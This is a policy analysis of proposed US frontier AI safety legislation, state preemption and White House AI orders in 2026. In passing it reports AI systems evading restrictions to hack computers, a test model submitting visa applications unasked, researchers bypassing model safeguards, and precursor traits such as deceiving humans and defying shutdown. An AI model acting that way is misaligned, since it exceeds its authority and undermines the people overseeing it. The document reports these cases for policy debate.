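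Maloy's position shows that preemption does not simply divide the caucus by party. She and Obernolte are both Republicans, and each can appeal to a long-held party principle, since Obernolte wants fewer burdens on business and Maloy wants less control from Washington. Obernolte has argued for a single rule, so the floor in Trahan's revised bill would be an obvious reason for him not to sign on to it, though he might object to some other change.

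Illinois's audit rule shows the practical difference. Suppose that Congress passed each version on 1 July 2027, six months before the state's audits begin:

| Approach | What would happen to Illinois's yearly audits |
|---|---|
| Full preemption | They would never start. Companies would face only the audits that federal law required, if any |
| Three-year freeze (June draft) | They could not start before July 2030. Federal audits every six months would take their place until then |
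| Uniform national standard (July FRONTIER Act) | They would probably give way to the bill's own yearly audit |
| Federal floor (both November proposals) | They would start in 2028 as planned, alongside the federal checks |

Of the four options, only a federal floor guarantees that Illinois can keep its audits. But two sets of auditors could then review the same company's records, which is roughly the duplication Obernolte wants to avoid. The simplest remedy would be for Illinois to accept a federal review in place of its own wherever the federal one is at least as strict, which Congress could encourage without overriding state law.

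### Casar's bill to ban superintelligence

George Whitesides wants the caucus to avoid a choice between doing nothing and banning AI. Casar, a founding member, has introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, probably the closest thing to a ban now before Congress. He chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-leaning Democrats, and wrote the bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent. They announced it on 3 September and released it on 23 September.

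The bill would not ban AI altogether. Casar said that it would not pause all AI systems, and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) records. Its main provisions are still far more drastic than anything in the other members' bills:

- **A permanent ban.** Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence.
- **A ban on warning signs.** Nobody could develop, own, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. These include the ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, help design weapons of mass destruction, or automate AI research.
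- **A pause.** Developers would have to stop work on advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules.
- **A Department of Artificial Intelligence.** Companies would submit plans to this new cabinet department before they began development, and would need its final approval before releasing a model to the public.
- **Prison.** Violators could face up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.
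- **Diplomacy.** The United States would seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence, and would use tools such as export controls.

The ban's reach depends on its definitions. Superintelligence usually means an AI that greatly exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary by sponsors Sanders and Casar, sets a much lower bar. It includes any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system that could easily be modified to reach that level. An AI about as good as an ordinary employee at most office work might qualify. The summary also includes systems capable of planning and carrying out the "disempowerment of humanity", which is closer to what most people fear.

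### The case for stopping now

The sponsors argue that the companies have lost control of their models and should not be allowed to make them more powerful until they regain it. They cite last summer's attacks as their main evidence. "Cutting-edge AI technology is less regulated than the average food truck," Casar said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

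The sponsors also say that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have not done enough to honor their own commitments. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. This is probably the sponsors' best argument, because the companies have already conceded that there is a point at which they ought to stop. Each company now decides for itself whether it has reached that point. Casar said that letting firms act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

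Faster AI progress makes the argument more urgent. In November the testing group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If AI speeds up AI development, the slow timetables of the members' two broader safety bills become a bigger problem.

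Some calls for a pause have come from inside the industry. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that in 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI labs to pause for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the labs refused. It also cites more recent support from Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hassabis would back a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Amodei favored trying to slow down if other countries did.

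Casar's bill would pause American development first and seek agreements with other countries afterward. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international deal. If Chinese developers kept going, a long American pause could leave the most capable models with companies that US law cannot reach. A short pause would carry less risk, but the bill's pause has no fixed end. It would last until a department that does not yet exist had written its rules.

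### The case against

Del Schlangen makes the most detailed case against the bill in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason. Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would punish companies for what a system could do, even if it had done no harm. The bill defines a precursor as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Sanders and Casar said in September that current models can automate research to build smarter AI and get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both traits are on their list of precursors. By the sponsors' own account, then, the bill would outlaw models that the leading companies have today.

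Some supporters would accept that result because they want a pause, but it is awkward for Casar, who presents the bill as a ban on future machines that leaves most current AI alone. Schlangen also points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which should worry engineers who aren't sure what their model can do.

The list might discourage testing. A company whose thorough tests showed that its model could deceive people would have proved that it owned an illegal system, while a more careless company might never find out. The sponsors' summary partly addresses this problem, because the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could repair a model before anyone went to prison. The bill would work better if it clearly protected companies that reported what they found.

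Steinhauser, who had opposed the June draft as too weak, thought this bill went too far. He gave Sanders and Casar credit for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". In the Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cited, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but someone with that view could support the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act or Casar's ban, so the poll doesn't show which the public prefers.

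The three bills would treat the same model very differently. Suppose Tarnbrook, the hypothetical company whose model found a water utility's passwords, builds a new research model that does half the work of designing its successor. Tarnbrook keeps the research model in-house.

- Under the FRONTIER Act of July, Tarnbrook could go on using the model. It would have to assess any catastrophic risk from it, send the government a confidential summary every three months and let its verifier review the safeguards.
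- Under the December draft of the SAFE AI Act, federal evaluators would test the model before Tarnbrook's staff used it. The federal standards office could then limit how fast the company improved its models, or require people to oversee the work.
- Under Casar's bill, Tarnbrook could not legally own the model. Keeping it from the public would be no defense, and the executives who approved it might face prison.

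### What both camps could support

Casar later proposed a smaller measure in an interview released on 11 November. It would be a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which means AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He called it an important priority for the new Congress and thought some Republicans might support it. He may be right about the Republicans. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, have already found common cause against data centers.

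The skinny bill would also be similar to the provision in the SAFE AI draft that gives the federal standards office power over automated AI research. But Casar would write the ban into law, while Jacobs, Maloy and Don Beyer would let officials decide when to impose one. Officials could respond faster as the technology changed, but a future administration that disliked the power could leave it unused.

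Members on both sides could also agree on several less dramatic measures:

- **Reliable shutdown.** Casar wants to ban systems that can defy a shutdown command, which fits well with the AI Kill Switch Act by Lieu and Nathaniel Moran.
- **Mandatory disclosure.** Moran's incident reporting bill might force companies to disclose some of what Casar could not get from them by letter.
- **Talks with China.** Casar's bill calls for international agreements. Ro Khanna, another founding member, has asked for one with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which is a much more modest goal than a worldwide ban.

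None of these requires members to agree on whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. Moran has already put his name to two of them.

The skinny bill would be hard to write. When the interviewer asked how a ban on self-improvement would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, but according to Reason that bill uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The closest provision is its ban on systems that can automate AI research or "greatly accelerate" it, and a good coding assistant might already do that. A rule that people must approve each major step in training a new model would be easier to check. It would also let companies keep the tools their engineers use every day, so Republicans would probably find it easier to support.

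## The White House's position and the Republican members

Eight Republicans joined the caucus, which wants federal AI safeguards, while President Trump was arguing that the country hardly needed any. Smalley found the Republican turnout notable "given the White House's steadfast opposition to regulating AI". That description is accurate for state rules, which Trump has fought since 2025. He has usually opposed binding federal rules too, but in June 2026 his administration imposed some on two AI models. Since the summer it has also set up a good deal of oversight, almost all of it voluntary.

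### The order against state AI laws

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It cannot repeal a state law. When Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, he therefore had to rely on lawsuits, federal money and a request to Congress. His main instructions, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), were these:

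- The Justice Department would set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.
- Other agencies would consider withholding discretionary grants from states that pass or enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state ones.
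- Two White House advisers would draft a law to preempt state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy.

Trump exempted some state rules from the draft law: those on child safety, most on data centers and computing infrastructure, and those on how state governments buy and use AI. The exemptions don't cover the rest of the order, so it doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from listing one as onerous.

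None of the exemptions covers the state laws on frontier models. Trump also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that make developers disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. Safety frameworks and incident reports are disclosures, so the laws of California, New York and Illinois are plausible targets.

The best-known target so far has been a different kind of law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump criticized in the order. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit against the ban by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that Colorado repealed its law in May 2026 and passed a narrower one. The lawsuit may have contributed, though legislators can have other reasons to rewrite a complicated law. The order did not deter Illinois, which adopted its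 frontier safety law seven months later.

Although Trump's executive order targets state AI regulation, he asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and said at the signing that AI developers need "a central source of approval", according to Hendrix's *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (2025). In March 2026, the White House published its framework for the federal AI law it wants Congress to pass. A week later, Republican members of Congress were voicing different views on how AI affects children, and nobody had a plan for passing a bill, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026). The White House has been much clearer about which state rules the law should remove than about what should replace them.

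### Voluntary tests and the June order

Trump's second major order, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, deals with the security risks of frontier models. He had postponed a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead, according to O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can then choose whether to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. Before the order, the federal AI standards office had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons,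 according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that nothing "in this section" authorizes a licensing or preclearance requirement. This is narrower than Mills's report that the order "explicitly" rules out mandatory licensing. An agency can't use the voluntary framework as its legal basis for demanding a license, but it keeps whatever powers it has under other laws. The order also can't prevent Congress from requiring licenses.

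The framework ties the government's access to a planned release. This gap matters to the caucus because OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could have asked the government to assess the model during development, but it didn't have to.

Outsiders also have difficulty judging how well the framework works. On 9 September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish it and develop it openly (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Members of Congress cannot assess whether voluntary testing is enough without seeing what the companies have agreed to do.

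### Export licenses for two Anthropic models

According to Mills, the Commerce Department acted without a new law on 12 June, ten days after the June order, when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export license for the company's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic would have needed a license to transfer the models abroad or to give access to foreigners in the United States, including its own foreign employees. The department acted after researchers found a way around the models' safeguards that might have let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

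Anthropic could not exclude all foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. On 26 June the department let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mills calls these the first export controls that the United States applied directly to model weights.

The administration imposed a binding federal restriction on two named models, on safety grounds and under existing law, and withdrew it after 18 days. This is hard to reconcile with steadfast opposition to regulation, but an emergency measure against one company is different from support for permanent rules for the whole industry.

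The episode also strengthens the case for a law. Apparently, no published standard set out in advance when the government would step in or what Anthropic had to fix. A company that fears sudden government action might prefer the FRONTIER Act's notice and hearings, even though the bill would impose other duties.

### From "hoax" to outside auditors

Trump's language was most hostile in mid-September, after industry figures publicly warned about frontier models. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that he called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

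Two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed a safety pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, with the heads of several of those companies. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They promised internal controls and independent audits. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes a description of the pledge as "almost like a constitution", though no court can enforce it.

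The caucus has paid too little attention to the signatories' statement in the pledge that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", quoted in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The statement doesn't commit Trump to anything, and on the same day he explained why the companies could regulate themselves: "Because they're outstanding people." But a Republican who wants to turn the audits into law can now cite a document the president signed.

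Trump's new AI task force took its first action in October, in response to an incident in which a test model from Anthropic submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the task force's vice chairs, the defense official Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches and hacks.

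The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It also agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks. It did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting.

In the most recent step, on 3 December, the six companies accepted deadlines for promises that previously had none. By 31 December, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

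The White House now asks for several of the same things as caucus members, but without their means of enforcement:

| Subject | White House arrangements | Bills by caucus members |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Six companies each hire an auditor | FRONTIER Act: a yearly audit of every large frontier developer |
| Incidents | Companies are expected to report promptly; no fixed deadline | FRONTIER Act: a report within 72 hours |
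| Tests before release | Voluntary, with access for up to 30 days | SAFE AI Act draft: required |
| Stopping a model | Export controls and other existing laws | Both: emergency powers written for AI |
| Penalty for a broken promise | None, unless the company also breaks a law | Both: civil penalties |

Suppose Tarnbrook, the hypothetical company whose model found a water utility's passwords, never signed the pledge. It would not have to hire an auditor. If it also kept quiet about the near miss, the task force could criticize it for that but probably could not fine it.

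The voluntary system relies heavily on officials close to the president. In November the Associated Press reported that staff at the federal AI standards office, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office. The story, which PBS News carried as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), raised concerns about the center's independence. Lori Trahan had made a related argument in September, when she told an audience in Washington that her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".

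The White House does not seem to have responded publicly to the caucus, and neither Smalley nor Newsweek reported any comment. That may reflect how little a new caucus can do. The silence is convenient for the eight Republican members, who haven't had to choose between the group and the president.

### The administration's case

Trump's main argument is that the United States is competing with China and other rivals. In the December order he wrote that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win it. Speaker Mike Johnson made the same point in September, saying that companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that the United States would lose its edge over China if the government imposed a moratorium.

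This is a serious objection to Greg Casar's open-ended pause. It is much weaker against an incident report, which takes a few people a few days and doesn't delay a model. Mandatory testing falls in between. Senator Mark Warner's bill, which Republican Senator Ted Cruz blocked on 29 September, would have given a federal board access to new models at least 45 days before release. The June order already invites companies to provide access for up to 30 days, before an earlier stage of release. The administration seems to accept a delay of roughly that length if the company agrees. But under a voluntary system, a company that takes the test loses a month to any competitor that skips it. Requiring the test for everyone would remove that disadvantage against American competitors, but not against Chinese ones.

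The second argument is about cost. Trump says that removing earlier federal rules brought in trillions of dollars of investment. Companies do have to pay for audits and lawyers, and some rules will turn out to be useless. But switching off two of its main products worldwide, as Anthropic did in June, probably costs a company much more than a yearly audit.

Besides objecting to a patchwork of 50 sets of rules, Trump complains that some state laws force ideological bias into models and that some regulate business beyond the state's borders. The complaint about bias concerns laws like Colorado's and has little to do with frontier safety. The complaint about borders is stronger and resembles Jay Obernolte's case for a single national rule. Congress could address both the patchwork and the regulation across state borders by passing a federal law. The president has asked for one, but his task force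 left new laws off its first agenda.

The Anthropic letter and his June order give some support to Trump's claim that the government already has enough power. The order told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But these powers have limits. Export controls cover transfers abroad and to foreigners, so they are poorly suited to a model that is dangerous at home, and prosecutors usually act after the damage is done. Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether the federal government has any legal way to order an industry-wide slowdown.

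### Why Republicans joined

The eight could join the caucus without rejecting this case. The founders want to keep the United States ahead in AI, which is also Trump's stated aim, and they promise "targeted" rules. A caucus can't vote on bills, so joining didn't require a Republican to vote against the president. The timing also helped, because the members had just won re-election and their next primaries, in which Trump's endorsement matters most, were more than a year away.

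Nathaniel Moran has given the fullest explanation. In the launch statement, Representative George Whitesides quotes him as saying that AI "affects every American", that the caucus is a place to "find the areas of consensus", and that "Congress needs to be prepared". These remarks don't directly contradict the White House, but Moran's AI Kill Switch Act does to some extent. Trump says he already has the power he needs, while the bill would give the Department of Homeland Security new power to order shutdowns of AI models, according to Roll Call.

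A Republican who supports the bill can reasonably tell the White House that it adds to the White House's authority. The bill would strengthen a department that Trump controls, and he would be president for roughly the first two years of any law passed in 2027. AI companies prefer voluntary arrangements and may be harder to persuade than the president.

**Jay Obernolte** is closest to the administration's position on state laws. His June draft included a national framework and a freeze on state rules for AI development, which was much of what the December order had asked for. He wants clear national rules for the largest developers and has shown more interest than Trump in making them enforceable. His bill to write the federal AI standards office into law has looked more important since the report about the office's staff, although the bill would need specific wording to stop informal reporting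 to the White House.

**Celeste Maloy** disagrees with the administration more openly. She supports mandatory outside checks and wants Utah to keep the right to set its own safeguards. In its analysis of the December order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) listed Utah's AI consumer protection law with Colorado's and California's laws as notable examples of state regulation. Utah's law does not fit any of the exemptions for the proposed federal law. The Commerce Department could in theory call it onerous and cut some of the state's funding, or name it as a law that promotes innovation, which the order also allows. Either way, a federal official would be judging a Republican state's consumer law, which gives all three Utah members a local reason to want a say in any national standard, whatever they think about superintelligence.

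The other five Republicans are Ben Cline, Mike Flood, Pat Harrigan, Mike Kennedy and Blake Moore. The launch statement quotes only the co-chairs, so it doesn't explain why these five joined. Committee work may be a factor for three of them. Cline sits on Intelligence, Harrigan on Armed Services and Flood on Financial Services, and the founders' warnings about cyberattacks are relevant to all three committees. But this is guesswork, and some of the five may have joined mainly to hear the briefings.

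Other Republicans have gone further than the caucus without joining it:

- Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called for mandatory testing of models before release. He said he was glad that the administration was already doing some tests informally, but wanted to "put a little more process around it".
- Senator Todd Young of Indiana pressed the White House for more oversight and warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electric grids, according to Gold (2026), in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*.
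- Representative Mike Lawler of New York introduced the American AI Security Act with Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic caucus member. Mills reports that it would require developers to let the NSA examine powerful models before release.

Hawley's approach is probably the easiest for the eight Republicans to defend. They could argue that they are making the president's own arrangements permanent, starting with the audits and incident reports he has already asked for. That argument would be harder to make for measures he has never supported, such as the SAFE AI Act's power to limit the pace of development.

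### What the polls show

The founders also had public opinion on their side. They cited midterm polling in which 43% of voters trusted neither party to manage AI, but Smalley's article omits the pollster, date, sample and wording. In a Quinnipiac poll reported by Newsweek, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails, 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies, and more than half thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Newsweek also omits the date, sample and wording.

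Chance alone could not explain the 91%. A well-run poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of at most about three percentage points, and even a much smaller sample would show a large majority. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample, and everyone who did not want guardrails was a Republican, 70% of Republicans would still have wanted them. Unless the sample was badly skewed, Moran and his colleagues are unlikely to disagree with most of their own voters on the general idea.

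However, the figure covers only the general idea of guardrails, and even the voluntary pledge that Trump signed in September could count as one. Trump even used the word for his own presidency. As Newsweek reports it, the finding also doesn't account for any drawbacks. People might answer differently if the question mentioned slower medical research or a Chinese lead in AI, and lawmakers would learn much more from a poll that included those trade-offs.

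The distrust of company leaders bears more directly on the dispute with the White House, because Trump's arrangements depend on executives keeping their word and about three-quarters of Americans don't trust those executives. This distrust doesn't prove that federal inspectors would do better, or that voters trust Congress more. The 43% who trust neither party may be open to a bipartisan group, but they may equally have given up on Washington. None of these figures show that anyone would change their vote over an AI bill, which is what a Republican would most want to know before opposing the president on one.

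## The steps from caucus support to a law

Don Beyer hopes to have an AI safety bill on the president's desk in the first half of 2027. The 120th Congress convenes on 3 January, which leaves just under six months for the sponsors to reintroduce their bill, committees to approve it, both chambers to pass it, and the House and Senate to agree on one text. Suppose committee approval, the House vote, the Senate vote and the final agreement each had an 80% chance of happening on schedule if the previous step did. The bill would then have about a 41% chance of reaching the president by the end of June.

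### The letter of 16 September

On 16 September 2026, Beyer and Lori Trahan led a group of seven Democrats and three Republicans who asked House leaders to act urgently on AI. Six of the ten later joined the caucus: Beyer, Trahan, Jay Obernolte, Ted Lieu, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee. The other four were Democrats Gabe Amo and Veronica Escobar, and Republicans Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick.

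The signers called last summer's attacks by AI agents "warning shots" in the text released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. They also argued that the House didn't have to start from scratch, because committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills and members had others ready for committees to consider.

The letter was poorly timed. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) had reported the day before that Speaker Mike Johnson did not plan any action on AI before the House left for a six-week break lasting until after the election. On the day of the letter, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the chance to act before the midterms "essentially shut". By the end of the month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before November was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds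 us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

The House adjourned without passing a frontier AI bill. The caucus has almost three times as many members as the letter had signers, but it would probably have received the same answer, because the Speaker controls which bills come to the floor. The delay also wasted earlier work, because bills that lapse in January lose their committee approval.

### What the election changed

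Democrats won at least 260 of the 435 House seats in November, and two more Louisiana seats depend on runoffs. In the Senate they will have 56 of the 100 votes, counting two independents who sit with them. If every member votes and the Democrats stay united, the arithmetic is:

| Vote | Votes needed | Democrats have | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House: pass a bill under normal rules | 218 | 260–262 | 0 |
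| House: pass a bill by the fast procedure | 290 | 260–262 | 28–30 |
| Senate: end debate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate: pass a bill | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| House: override a veto | 290 | 260–262 | 28–30 |
| Senate: override a veto | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The weakest assumption is that all the Democrats and both independents would vote for the bill. Bernie Sanders, one of the independents, wants to ban superintelligence and might not vote for a bill that only regulates it. The Democrats would need one more Republican vote for each senator they lose.

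Democrats have a much larger margin in the House, where they could lose 42 of their own members and still pass a bill alone. A bill could therefore pass even if all 21 Democrats in the caucus opposed it, and votes from the caucus's eight Republicans would not change the result. Those Republicans' support would matter more as a signal to Republican senators, whose votes Democrats need.

### Through the House committees

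Reintroducing a bill takes almost no time, but getting leaders to notice it is harder. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats plan a "flood" of bills on AI systems and data centers. In September, Republican Russell Fry of South Carolina and Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, who is now a founding member of the AI safety caucus, were also setting up a rival group, an Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses. Solender reports that it too wants to start work on a federal AI framework.

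The caucus could help most by bringing the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act together before January to combine their bills, or at least agree on the parts they share, such as incident reports. It could then ask all 29 members to cosponsor the result. A bill with eight Republican cosponsors would be useful to House leaders choosing among dozens of AI bills. If the caucus endorsed five different bills, its support would help each one much less.

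The Speaker then refers the bill to committees, in practice on the advice of the House parliamentarian. A broad AI bill can go to several at once. Energy and Commerce could claim jurisdiction over rules for companies, and Science over the federal AI standards office. Judiciary would probably claim the FRONTIER Act's prison terms and the SAFE AI Act's liability rule. Each committee would usually hold hearings, then amend the bill and vote on it in a session called a markup. The Speaker can give some committees a deadline, which Beyer's timetable would almost certainly require.

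Democrats usually give the chair to the member who led their side in the minority. On that basis the likely chairs are:

- **House Energy and Commerce:** Frank Pallone of New Jersey
- **House Science:** Zoe Lofgren of California, a founding member of the caucus
- **House Judiciary:** Jamie Raskin of Maryland
- **Senate Commerce:** Maria Cantwell of Washington

The caucus's biggest gain from the election would be Lofgren's chairmanship, which would let her schedule the committee's hearings and markups. Trahan's office said in September that Beyer sits on the committee, so the caucus may have one more member there than the Clerk's 2025 list shows. The five caucus members on Energy and Commerce can suggest witnesses and offer amendments, but Pallone would decide whether that committee takes up the bill.

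Cantwell recently joined a Republican, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, in urging the administration to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyberattacks, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. That was a request to officials, so it gives little indication of which bill she would move first.

Investigations may make up much of the early agenda. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers have said they will look into once they can issue subpoenas. On 23 November the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the chipmaker Nvidia and of what he called a "corrupt abuse of power" by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his department. This takes up committee time and creates a problem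 for the caucus, because both of the broad bills from its members would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers over AI models. Democrats who think Lutnick abuses the powers he has may want to give the new ones to someone else or add stronger court review.

### The House vote

Leaders can bring the bill to the floor in two ways. In the normal procedure, the Rules Committee, which the Speaker's party controls, sets the terms of debate, and a simple majority passes the bill. The faster procedure, suspension of the rules, limits debate to 40 minutes and allows no floor amendments, but the bill needs two-thirds of those voting.

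Democrats don't need the fast procedure, but a vote under it would give an early indication of whether a veto override was realistic, because both require the same 28 to 30 Republicans. The caucus's eight Republicans are less than a third of that number. Even a successful vote would be only a rough guide, because members of both parties sometimes vote for a bill and then decline to override the president's veto.

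Members who can't persuade a chair or the Speaker have one formal option, a discharge petition, which can force a vote on a bill held back in committee if 218 members sign it. If all 29 caucus members signed, they would need another 189 signatures. Majority members are usually reluctant to sign a petition against their own leaders, so threatening one may be more useful than filing it.

Democratic defections are the more likely danger. Progressive and centrist Democrats each have a caucus with far more than 43 members, so either group could defeat a bill it found too weak or too strict if all the Republicans voted no. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressives' caucus, also belongs to the AI safety caucus, so its co-chairs should at least hear early about any objections from progressives.

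### Sixty votes in the Senate

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate because any senator can keep debate going until three-fifths of the chamber votes to end it. The Senate can skip that vote if nobody objects, but a single senator can prevent this by objecting. Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's testing bill this way in September.

Democrats could change the rule with a simple majority, as each party has already done for nominations. But they would gain little on this subject, because Republicans would have less reason to take part and Democrats would still need 11 of them to override a veto by President Trump.

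In 2026, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to reach a deal with Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disagreements over how far the bill should go, but still called it the most likely route to action that year.

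Negotiators discussed a "duty of care", which would legally require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have asked them for proof, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the senators also wanted to involve federal courts. This duty is more flexible than the detailed lists in the FRONTIER Act, but companies would not know exactly what "reasonable" meant until an official or a judge told them, perhaps after an accident.

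By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any markup "would have to be during a lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said. None of the three serious frontier AI bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared in early December came from these talks.

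Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had already introduced another bipartisan bill, S. 2938, which would set up a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. Solender reports that in September they asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". The bill is closer to the SAFE AI Act than to the FRONTIER Act because it relies on the government to examine the models. It also has to be reintroduced in January, when Blumenthal will be in the majority.

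Democrats could look for the four Republicans they need among senators who have already shown an interest. Hawley and Todd Young both want more oversight, and Cruz has at least negotiated. If all three can support the same text, Democrats would need one more.

Cruz may require the largest concession of the three. The September draft would have overridden state AI laws, while both House bills now let states set stricter rules. If Democrats gave up that freedom to win Cruz's vote, they could lose some of their own senators and most of the advocates. The groups that wrote to Senate leaders in September warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards", in a letter ARI published. Democrats might do better to look for a Republican senator who wants to protect their own state's laws, as Celeste Maloy does in the House.

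The caucus had no senators at its launch, but its Republicans can talk to the senators from their states. Moran, for example, could talk to Cruz, since both represent Texas. The caucus could also invite senators to join. Hawley, Blumenthal and Young would be obvious choices, and asking them would take little effort.

### One text, and the president's signature

The two chambers often pass different versions of a bill. They can then appoint a conference committee to write a compromise, or send amendments back and forth until both accept the same wording. Either way, both chambers have to vote again, and opponents in the Senate can again force a vote that needs 60 senators to pass. House and Senate leaders mostly choose who negotiates. The caucus can shorten this stage only by doing some of the work beforehand, for example by getting Senate sponsors to introduce the same text in January.

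Once the president receives the bill, he has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If he does neither while Congress is in session, it becomes law without his signature. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the Trump administration.

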